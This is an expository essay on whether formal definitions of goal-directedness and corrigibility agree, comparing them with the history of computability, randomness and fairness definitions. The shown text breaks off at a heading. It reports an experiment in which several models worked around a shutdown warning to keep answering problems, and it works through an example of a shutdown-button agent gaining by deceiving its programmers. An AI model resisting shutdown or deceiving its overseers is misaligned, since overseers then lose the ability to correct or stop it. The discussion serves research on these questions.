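# Do formal definitions of goal-directedness and corrigibility agree?

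## What counts as agreement between two definitions

AI safety researchers have tried to define goal-directedness, corrigibility, power-seeking and deception mathematically. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at an outcome. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its overseers, and not to undermine either. An agent seeks power when it acts to widen the range of goals it could achieve. Deception, on a common philosophical account, means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Each property has several rival definitions, and a system can satisfy one definition of a property but fail another.

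One reason to want exact definitions is that test results depend on them. *ShutdownMod* (2026) replays records of AI agents' work and tests how a model responds to a shutdown request at different points. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of what an agent does with a search for signs of goals inside the model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later questions anyway. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) did so between 88% and 95% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind then added an explanation of how to comply to a firm shutdown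 instruction, and the resistance disappeared in all three models it tested. The original result counts as resistance if resistance is defined by behaviour alone, but it may count as a misunderstanding if the definition depends on what the model was trying to do.

Researchers also need definitions to prove theorems. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had to define power before they could prove that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that simply maximises one stream of reward can meet all five of the conditions set out in *Corrigibility* in every environment of a certain class. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in that 2015 paper.

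Definitions also matter for regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, defines deception in its glossary as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". It also lists "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking", in quotation marks, as possible sources of risk, but the glossary has no entry for either. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill proposed in September 2026 by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would outlaw systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MeriTalk reports that the ban would also cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a test that turns a system's degree of intentionality into thresholds for managing risk. At level 0 a system only reacts; at level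 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect; at level 2 it holds a goal within a single context. If two reasonable definitions put the same system at different levels, the choice between them becomes a legal question.

### A mouse and the formal vocabulary

Most of the definitions use the same few pieces of mathematics, which a simple example can introduce. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

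The mouse's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the mouse might go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, wherever the cheese is. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and not getting it is worth −1, this policy has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. For a mouse that must take many steps, the usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another. A *reward function* is a utility function that scores states step by step.

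A *causal influence diagram* represents the same example as a graph. Its nodes are the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D and the resulting utility U. An arrow runs from S to D because the mouse sees the cheese, and arrows run from S and D to U because together they determine whether the mouse eats. Labelling D a decision and U a utility is the modeller's hypothesis, since the record of where the mouse went does not contain those labels.

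An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x to see what changes as a result. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse always finds it. An onlooker who sees the mouse go left can infer that the cheese is there, so the probability that the mouse eats, given that it went left, is 1. But if an experimenter puts the mouse on the left without checking where the cheese is, the probability is 0.5. This is the intervention do(D = left), where D is the mouse's direction. Some definitions of goal-directedness use the conditional probability, and others use the probability under intervention.

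Many authors would justify marking the mouse's move as a decision by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that ascribing them helps predict it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take this to mean that being a goal-directed agent is only a matter of how well the agent model fits, with no observer-independent fact behind it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise treats the stance as an optional perspective and tries to express it mathematically. The same idea has led to quite different formulas. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead ask whether the system would change its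 policy if its actions affected the world differently.

### Five grades of agreement

"Convergence" here means agreement between definitions. It has nothing to do with *instrumental convergence*, Nick Bostrom's thesis that some means, such as staying in operation, serve a wide range of final goals. Agreement comes in grades, which run from strongest to weakest as follows:

1. *Proved equivalence.* A theorem shows that both definitions pick out exactly the same systems wherever both apply, as happened with the rival definitions of computability.
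2. *Equivalence under added assumptions.* The theorem holds only if the agent or its environment meets some further condition.
3. *Implication.* Every system that meets one definition also meets the other, but not the reverse.
4. *The same ranking.* Two scores put a group of systems in the same order, with no theorem to explain why.
5. *The same verdict on chosen test cases.* The definitions give the same answer on the few examples that someone tried.

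An invented example shows how much can hide beneath the weakest grade. Let the cheese now lie on the right nine times in ten, and give each mouse two scores. Its *success* is how often it gets the cheese. Its *adaptation* is how much the cheese's position changes its behaviour:

P(goes right | do(S = right)) − P(goes right | do(S = left))

| Mouse | Chance of finding cheese on the right | Chance of finding cheese on the left | Success | Adaptation |
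|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Habitual | 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Careless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

The success and adaptation scores rank the habitual mouse and the careless mouse in opposite orders. The habitual mouse nearly always turns right, where the cheese nearly always is, so it scores higher than the careless mouse on success. It scores lower on adaptation because it barely responds when the cheese moves. Someone who tested only the perfect mouse and the random mouse would conclude that the scores agree.

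Whether success and adaptation agree depends on how likely the cheese is to be on each side. Let *a* be the chance that a mouse finds the cheese when it is on the left, and *b* the chance when it is on the right. Adaptation is *b* − (1 − *a*), or *a* + *b* − 1. If the two sides are equally likely, success is (*a* + *b*)/2, so adaptation equals 2 × success − 1. The two scores then carry the same information, and a cut-off on one translates into a cut-off on the other. Whatever the odds, a fully adaptive mouse always finds the cheese, because full adaptation requires *a* = *b* = 1. But a mouse can have perfect success without being adaptive. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that cannot turn left has perfect success and zero adaptation.

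Published measures behave in much the same way. MacDermott and colleagues computed two versions of MEG in a small gridworld. The first uses a utility function given in advance, and the second searches for the utility function that best fits the policy. As they mixed more random moves into a policy, both versions fell almost to zero, the first from 2.4 and the second from 26.1. They then scored optimal policies for goal regions of one, two, three and four squares. The first version gave 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, roughly halving between the smallest region and the largest. The second gave 34.3, 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4, with its highest average on the largest region, though repeated runs varied enough that its top two scores could trade places. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the pursuit of those squares alone, which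 is a narrower goal and harder to achieve by accident.

How much a shared ranking shows depends on which systems were ranked. A proof that two scores order every system alike would be among the strongest grades of agreement, but researchers have usually shown this only for a handful of policies. No grade by itself shows that the definitions were developed independently, without shared colleagues, tools or assumptions that would have made them agree anyway.

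### Where disagreement comes from

Some definitions disagree because their authors have different aims, and the shutdown problem is a clear example. Soares and colleagues described a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control even as it builds new systems. Elliott Thornley's later version, as Thorstad reports it, is narrower. It requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad's own version replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the requirement to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing such requests.

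Suppose an agent foresees that its own work will cause a catastrophe and asks its overseers to switch it off. It breaks Thornley's rule against causing the shutdown button to be pressed, but it is acceptable to Thorstad, who is asking whether people could stop a dangerous system in time. If a button press counts as a request to shut down, any agent that meets Thornley's two shutdown conditions also meets Thorstad's. This example shows that the converse is false, though neither author has made a mistake.

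For deception, neither the European Commission's definition nor the one used in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) implies the other. Under the paper's definition, the deceiver must intentionally cause the target's decision, the target must believe something false, and the deceiver must not believe it. A forecasting model that misleads its users week after week because its data are bad fits the Commission's wording but not the paper's definition. A single successful bluff meets the paper's definition but doesn't fit the Commission's wording.

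Other disagreements come from modelling the same system in different ways. Kenton and colleagues' mouse goes left or right on ice to find cheese, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. To test for agency, the experimenter changes the cheese's odds from 0.9 to 0.1, lets the mouse learn of the change, and checks whether it switches to going left. This test requires extra variables, called *mechanisms*, for the cheese's odds, the ice's slipperiness and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. MacDermott and colleagues object that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, yet the procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only when they are included. Their own measure, maximum entropy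 goal-directedness (MEG), gives the same result for both models.

The objection is a strong one, since *Discovering Agents* does not settle which variables are mechanisms. But the extra variables do add information, because they record that someone can change the odds and give the mouse time to adjust. The thermostat is a similar case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat carries on as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the larger system that includes the designers, who would have built a different thermostat had they known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, when an AI system is trained by trial and error and its policy is then frozen, the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not.

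*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system being modelled. The thermostat example doesn't seem to support so strong a conclusion. Whether the thermostat passes the test depends on whether its designers count as part of the system, but once someone has specified that, the test has a definite answer, and two people who disagree can find out why.

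The remaining possibility is that a definition fails to meet the conditions its proposers set for it. Soares and colleagues tried to build a corrigible agent by giving it one utility function for normal work and another, which rewards shutting down, for when the shutdown button has been pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and the button has a one-half chance of being pressed. The expected value of acting honestly is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If deceiving the programmers lowers the value of normal work by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, the expected value of deception is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent deceives them. If shutdown is instead worth far more than work, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. Choosing the shutdown reward carefully fixes this simple case, but Soares and colleagues reported that they knew of no utility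 function that met all their conditions.

Turner and colleagues also discarded their first candidate for a measure of power, the average value an agent could achieve across many reward functions. It included the reward from the agent's current state, which the agent could not control, and it tended to grow without limit as the weight on future rewards approached the weight on present ones. Their corrected measure, POWER, fixes both problems.

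It is not always obvious which kind of disagreement two definitions have. Kenton and colleagues object that a definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues might wrongly classify a rock as an agent if it is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Orseau and colleagues, however, were comparing how well a system can be described as an agent with how well it can be described as a device, and a rock has a very short description as a device. If their aim was prediction, the rock may not be a problem for their definition. But if they meant to capture systems that act for reasons, the rock is a counterexample and they would have to change the definition.

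## Rival definitions of computability, randomness and fairness

In three other fields, theorems have settled how rival definitions of the same idea are related. The definitions of computability are equivalent. The main definitions of randomness for infinite sequences are also equivalent, but slight changes to them produce definitions that are not. No risk score can meet all the definitions of fairness, except in two special cases.

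### Computability

Mathematicians used algorithms for two thousand years without an exact definition of one. Informally, an algorithm, or *effective method*, is a finite list of precise instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow without insight or ingenuity and finish in finitely many steps. This description was enough to recognise an algorithm, but not to prove that a problem has none. In the 1930s logicians proposed three exact definitions to replace it.

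Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene used the *λ-calculus*, a notation in which computing means substituting one expression into another. The formula λfx.f(f(x)), which applies a function f twice, is the numeral for 2, and the formula that applies f three times is the numeral for 3. The formula for adding one, λnfx.f(n(f, x)), takes a number n and applies f once more, so substituting 2 for n gives 3. A function on whole numbers is *λ-definable* if a single formula turns the numeral for each input into the numeral for the correct output.

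Kurt Gödel, adapting a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, called a function *general recursive* if some set of equations lets one deduce exactly one value for each input. For example, d(0) = 0 and d(n + 1) = d(n) + 2 define doubling. Alan Turing described a machine with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters next.

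Mathematicians prove such different definitions equivalent by showing that each formalism can simulate the others. Kleene (1981) explains the main device in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, which is to give every stage of a computation a code number. Elementary recursion can check whether a number codes a correct and finished computation, so a recursive function can search for the smallest such number and extract the answer from it. This works for both Turing machines and λ-formulas. In the other direction, Kleene had already shown that λ-formulas can carry out elementary recursion and the search for a smallest number, so every general recursive function is λ-definable. Church and Kleene published this equivalence in 1936. Turing linked his machines to λ-definability in an appendix to his own 1936 paper and gave the details in 1937.

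The people involved were only partly independent. Church and Kleene worked together at Princeton, and Gödel, who arrived there in 1933, proposed his definition after an argument with Church about λ-definability. Emil Post published the same idea as Turing in 1936, and Kleene describes Post's note as independent of Turing but not of the work at Princeton. Turing had his manuscript ready before he learned of the Princeton group's work, so his was the only definition reached independently of theirs.

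Turing's definition was also the one that persuaded Gödel. When Church proposed λ-definability as the definition of computability, Gödel called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel proposed a definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that it was included in λ-definability. Gödel then produced general recursiveness, but he later recalled that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that it covered every possible recursion. A proof that the two definitions agree could not remove that doubt, because both might leave out the same functions.

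Turing instead began by asking what a person does when calculating. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists his assumptions. The person has only finitely many relevant states of mind and can distinguish only finitely many kinds of symbol, take in only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and shift attention only a limited distance at a time. If so, a Turing machine can reproduce every step, and can therefore calculate anything that a person can calculate by rote. This gives a reason to think that Turing's definition leaves out no rote calculation. Gödel said that Turing's analysis made mechanical procedures a sharp concept for the first time.

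Church himself argued that each value of a calculable function should be provable in some system of logic, and that if each step of the proof is recursive, so is the function. *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*, in the same encyclopedia, reports Wilfried Sieg's objection that Church assumed the steps were recursive without arguing for it. Robin Gandy added that mathematicians might one day find a rule of proof whose steps are not recursive. Church knew of this possibility but thought it remote. The logician Józef Pepis believed he could show that some calculable functions were not recursive, and Church told him that finding one would mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic".

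The three definitions are provably equivalent. The claim that they capture the informal idea of effective calculability is the *Church–Turing thesis*, which Post insisted on treating as a working hypothesis in need of "continual verification". Since 1936, every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

### Randomness

A fair coin is as likely to produce a thousand heads as any other sequence of a thousand tosses, yet only the run of heads looks suspicious. To say why, mathematicians needed a definition that applies to a single sequence. Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, describe three approaches for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s:

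- *Incompressibility.* No program much shorter than an opening stretch of the sequence can print that stretch.
- *Typicality.* The sequence passes every statistical test that a program can specify. A test is a list of ever smaller sets of sequences, the *i*th with probability at most 2⁻ⁱ, and a sequence fails if it lies in all of them.
- *Unpredictability.* No effective betting strategy, starting with finite capital and taking fair bets on each digit, can win an unlimited amount.

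One example is a sequence in which every second digit copies the one before it and the others come from coin tosses. The chance that a fair coin produces this pattern for 2*k* digits is 2⁻ᵏ, so the sequence fails a test for copied digits. A gambler who bets everything on each copy, and nothing on the other digits, multiplies the starting capital by 2ᵏ. A program can store the *k* free digits and print each twice, which saves nearly *k* digits. The small probability, the large winnings and the short program all result from the copied digits.

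The general theorem needed a more careful notion of a program. Per Martin-Löf, who introduced the definition by tests in 1966, had found that with ordinary programs no infinite sequence is incompressible in the simplest sense. Every sequence has infinitely many opening stretches, of length *n*, that one can shorten by about log *n* digits. The remedy is to allow only *prefix-free* programs, none of which is the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each one ends. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest such program that prints *x*. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that a sequence *A* passes all of Martin-Löf's tests if and only if there is a constant *c* such that, for every *n*,

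K(first *n* digits of *A*) ≥ *n* − *c*.

Schnorr also proved that these are exactly the sequences that no *computably enumerable* betting strategy can beat. For such a strategy, a program can produce ever better lower estimates of the gambler's capital, but it need not be able to say how close an estimate is. Schnorr thought this an odd thing to allow, and *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) records that he called the sequences that survive such strategies "hyperrandom" because he considered the requirement too strict. He proposed two weaker ones:

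| Notion | Strategies the sequence must withstand | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf randomness | Those whose capital a program can estimate from below | Capital grows without limit |
| Computable randomness | Those whose capital a program can compute to any accuracy | Capital grows without limit |
| Schnorr randomness | Those whose capital a program can compute to any accuracy | Capital keeps overtaking some computable bound that itself grows without limit |

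Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither implication reverses. Changing a few words in the test definition of Martin-Löf randomness gives Schnorr randomness: the *i*th set must have a probability of exactly 2⁻ⁱ instead of at most 2⁻ⁱ. This change lets in more sequences, though few readers would guess that from the wording.

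André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn proved that the three notions differ only among *high* sequences, which hold enough information to compute a function that eventually outgrows every computable function. Someone who checked only sequences that are not high would find that the three notions always agree.

The same term can also refer to different definitions. *Randomness?* (2019) applies "Schnorr random" to sequences that beat all computably enumerable strategies, which makes it equivalent to Martin-Löf randomness, and warns that other authors use the term for a weaker notion. Researchers also disagree about what the equivalence theorem achieves. *Randomness*, an encyclopedia-style survey, takes it as evidence that Martin-Löf's definition matches intuition, whereas *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) argues that matching intuition is the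 wrong test.

### Fairness

Some US courts use tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that one such tool, COMPAS, had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both claims were correct.

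Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, formalised the dispute as three conditions. *Calibration within groups* requires that 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. *Balance for the positive class* requires people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. *Balance for the negative class* requires the same for people who do not reoffend. The balance conditions generalise equal error rates from yes-or-no labels to scores.

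Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. Fifty people in A and 40 in B will reoffend. A tool scores everyone either 0.6, which counts as high risk, or 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 45 | 30 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 30 | 20 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 5 | 10 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 20 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
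| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The scores are calibrated. In each group, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend (45 of 75 in group A and 30 of 50 in group B), as do 20% of those with a score of 0.2. But people who will not reoffend are almost twice as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B.

Equalising the error rates breaks the other condition. If a tool wrongly flags 40% of non-reoffenders and misses 20% of reoffenders in both groups, it flags 60 people in group A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 56 in group B, of whom 32 reoffend. A high-risk label then means a 67% chance of reoffending in group A and a 57% chance in group B.

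No cleverer tool can escape, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *x* the average score of its reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, they must average out to the true rate:

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*) whenever *x* is less than 1.

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so *p* must also be the same unless *x* = 1. In that case *y* = 0, and the scores predict everyone's behaviour perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They also showed that a score can nearly meet all three only if one of those cases nearly holds.

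Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a matching result for labels. If FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of high-risk people who reoffend, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is the same in two groups but *p* differs, at least one error rate must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova's first version (2016) gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. With these figures, the formula gives a PPV of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as Northpointe had said.

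The two versions of the paper also differ on whether calibration guarantees equal PPV. The 2016 version treats equal PPV as a consequence of calibration, while the 2017 version points out that this can fail when a score has many levels. If most people labelled high-risk score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the label corresponds to a different risk in each group even though every score is accurate. With only two levels, as in the example above, calibration does guarantee equal PPV.

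### What to ask of other definitions

The computability case had a common domain, explicit translations and no surviving counterexample, and one can ask for all of these elsewhere.

Two definitions have a common domain when both apply to the same objects. Church considered only functions of positive integers, while Turing also covered real numbers, so their definitions are equivalent where they overlap. Definitions with a common domain can still conflict. The fairness conditions all apply to the same scores and people, which let Kleinberg and colleagues prove that they conflict. For goal-directedness, a common domain has to be set up first. Only the test in *Discovering Agents* needs mechanism variables, so a fair comparison with MEG has to start from a model that includes them.

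An explicit translation turns anything that satisfies one definition into something that satisfies the other. Kleene's coding does this for computations, and the proof of the Levin–Schnorr theorem converts any test that a sequence fails into a program that compresses the sequence. Trying to write a translation also exposes assumptions, such as the even odds on the cheese's position that made the mice's success and adaptation scores interchangeable. An author who reports that two measures of goal-directedness "usually agree" should be able to name the condition under which they agree.

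The search for counterexamples has to be serious. In 1932 Church had almost convinced himself that no λ-formula could subtract one from a number when Kleene brought him a formula that did. When Church later proposed his thesis, Kleene tried to disprove it, but changed his mind overnight when he saw that the standard method for constructing a function outside the class of λ-definable functions would not yield a computable one. An equivalence theorem shows that two definitions classify every system the same way, but both may still misclassify some systems. If two definitions of corrigibility were proved equivalent, an agent that satisfied both and still manipulated its overseers would count against both.

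## Measuring goal-directedness from observed behaviour

Every policy maximises some utility function. A mouse that walks in circles and ignores the cheese is a perfect maximiser of a utility function that gives 1 for each step of that circle and 0 for anything else. The same construction works for a rock. A useful definition of goal-directedness must therefore discount goals that are merely descriptions of the behaviour.

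Several definitions are meant to measure goal-directedness using only an environment and either a policy or a record of its actions. They do not require intervening on the environment to see whether the policy changes, or looking inside the system.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* is a rule that turns a system's past observations and actions into its next action. An *agent* is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action for that goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is easier to predict as an agent, because the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state. Described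 as a device, the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are short.

The comparison uses Bayes' rule and gives the two kinds of explanation even odds at the start. Let M(agent) be the probability that agents, averaged over all the goals they might have, would have produced the observed actions. Let M(device) be the same average for devices. Then

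P(agent | actions) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

Both averages are weighted. Under a *simplicity prior*, a goal whose shortest description takes *ℓ* bits has weight 2⁻ˡ, so a goal ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. A utility function that specifies every turn of a long and irregular path has a long description, so it has almost no weight.

However, description length alone cannot separate agents from devices. A program of fixed length can compute the best actions for any goal. That program plus the goal is itself a device, only slightly longer than the goal, so no amount of evidence could favour the agent explanation by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But an agent's planning time is not counted, so a goal that copies a device can receive a smaller penalty than the device itself,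 and everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on goals, from 2⁻ˡ to 2⁻²ˡ, but they offer this as an example and do not derive it. The doubling also penalises ordinary goals, reducing the weight of one that takes 20 bits to describe by a further factor of about a million.

The experiments avoided these difficulties by allowing only four goals. A triangle moved around a grid with red, green, blue and magenta balloons, and each goal was to reach one of the four. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and to what was in front of it. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

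| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
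| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The odds of being an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the triangle that wandered to the blue balloon and 940 to 1 for the one that went straight to the magenta balloon. The first triangle's moves provided more evidence because its journey was longer and the blue balloon was hard to reach. The probability therefore measures confidence that a system has a goal, and indicates little about how well or how single-mindedly the system pursues it.

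The result in the fifth row depends on the modellers' choice to let agents change goals partway. If agents could not change goals, the agent explanation would score 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the same moves would be classified as a device's. The classification in the last row means little, because guessing evenly among the four moves would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

### Better than chance

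MacDermott and colleagues designed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to measure a degree instead of a probability. For a single goal, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of expected utility that some policy can attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
2. From these, choose the policy that best predicts the observed one.
3. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

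Taking the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. Including every level allows for agents that pursue a goal badly. In symbols, if π is the observed policy and U the utility function,

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over the policies from step 1, *n* is the number of available actions, the sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

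The mouse from the earlier example goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, where the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. At each level of utility, the most random policy goes towards the cheese with the same probability whichever side the cheese is on. The next table gives scores for how well some of these policies predict the mouse's behaviour.

| Predicted chance of going towards the cheese | Expected utility of that policy | Average log probability of the mouse's moves | Improvement on chance |
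|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0.15 |

The best prediction is 0.8, which gives an average of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A chance prediction scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum. One mistake in five moves lowers the mouse's MEG by almost three-quarters.

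MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG has three properties they wanted from any such measure. One is that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. The standard method for inferring goals from behaviour lacks this property, so under that method a mouse that always finds the cheese would fit the goal better if the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that runs away from the cheese four times in five also scores 0.19. Anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

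MEG is zero for a policy that acts at random and cannot exceed the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions. A policy reaches that maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the goal, or the only worst one. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they offer more opportunities for evidence of a goal. MEG is also zero for anything the system cannot influence. If the mouse's moves made no difference to whether it ate, every policy would have the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility would choose its moves purely by chance.

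In a Markov decision process, the policies from step 1 have a known form, which MacDermott and colleagues call *soft-optimal*. The probability of each action *a* in state *s* is proportional to

exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*)).

Q is the value of taking the action, counting immediate and later utility and assuming the system keeps choosing in the same noisy way. β measures rationality. The policy is random at β = 0 and approaches the optimal policy as β grows. For the mouse that succeeds four times in five, β is ln 2. Computing MEG for a known goal then only requires finding the β that gives the best prediction. Raising β improves the prediction as long as the observed policy gets more utility than the predicting policy, and the search stops when they get the same utility.

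MEG for a known goal therefore depends on a policy only through its expected utility. All policies have the same score at β = 0, and the rest of the curve depends only on the observed policy's expected utility. Among policies that do better than chance, MEG ranks them in the same order as expected utility does. A very able system that hardly tries and a weak one that does its best will have the same MEG if they achieve the same expected utility.

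MEG is more useful when the goal is unknown. In that case, one computes it for every utility function in some class and takes the highest score. The trivial result could return here, because any deterministic policy has the maximum score for a utility function that rewards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend only on chosen variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative, since the text is its action. But if the chosen variables leave out the one that a system is pursuing, its score will be misleadingly low, so a low MEG is weak evidence that a system has no goals.

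One theorem limits how far ahead an observer has to look. Suppose a policy can affect a later outcome T only through an earlier state S, so that once S is known, the policy's actions carry no further information about T. Then the policy's MEG towards S is at least as high as its MEG towards T. For example, if the final positions of the mouse and the cheese determine whether the mouse eats, then the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards those positions as towards eating. The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility it leads to. MacDermott and colleagues call the earlier state a *pseudo-terminal goal* because the observer cannot tell whether the policy pursues S as a means or for its own sake.

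MacDermott and colleagues used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid, for the experiment in which they mixed random moves into a policy. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind blows it one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. The table gives MEG for the environment's own rewards and for the best utility function found using a small neural network.

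| Share of random moves | MEG, environment's rewards | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The tenfold gap in the first row is surprising, since nine-tenths of that policy's moves were optimal for the environment's rewards. The cliff is the likely reason. A stray move beside it can bring a penalty of 10, which sharply lowers the policy's total reward but leaves most of its moves easy to predict. A utility function with a smaller penalty for falling would fit those moves much better.

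### Contrived goals

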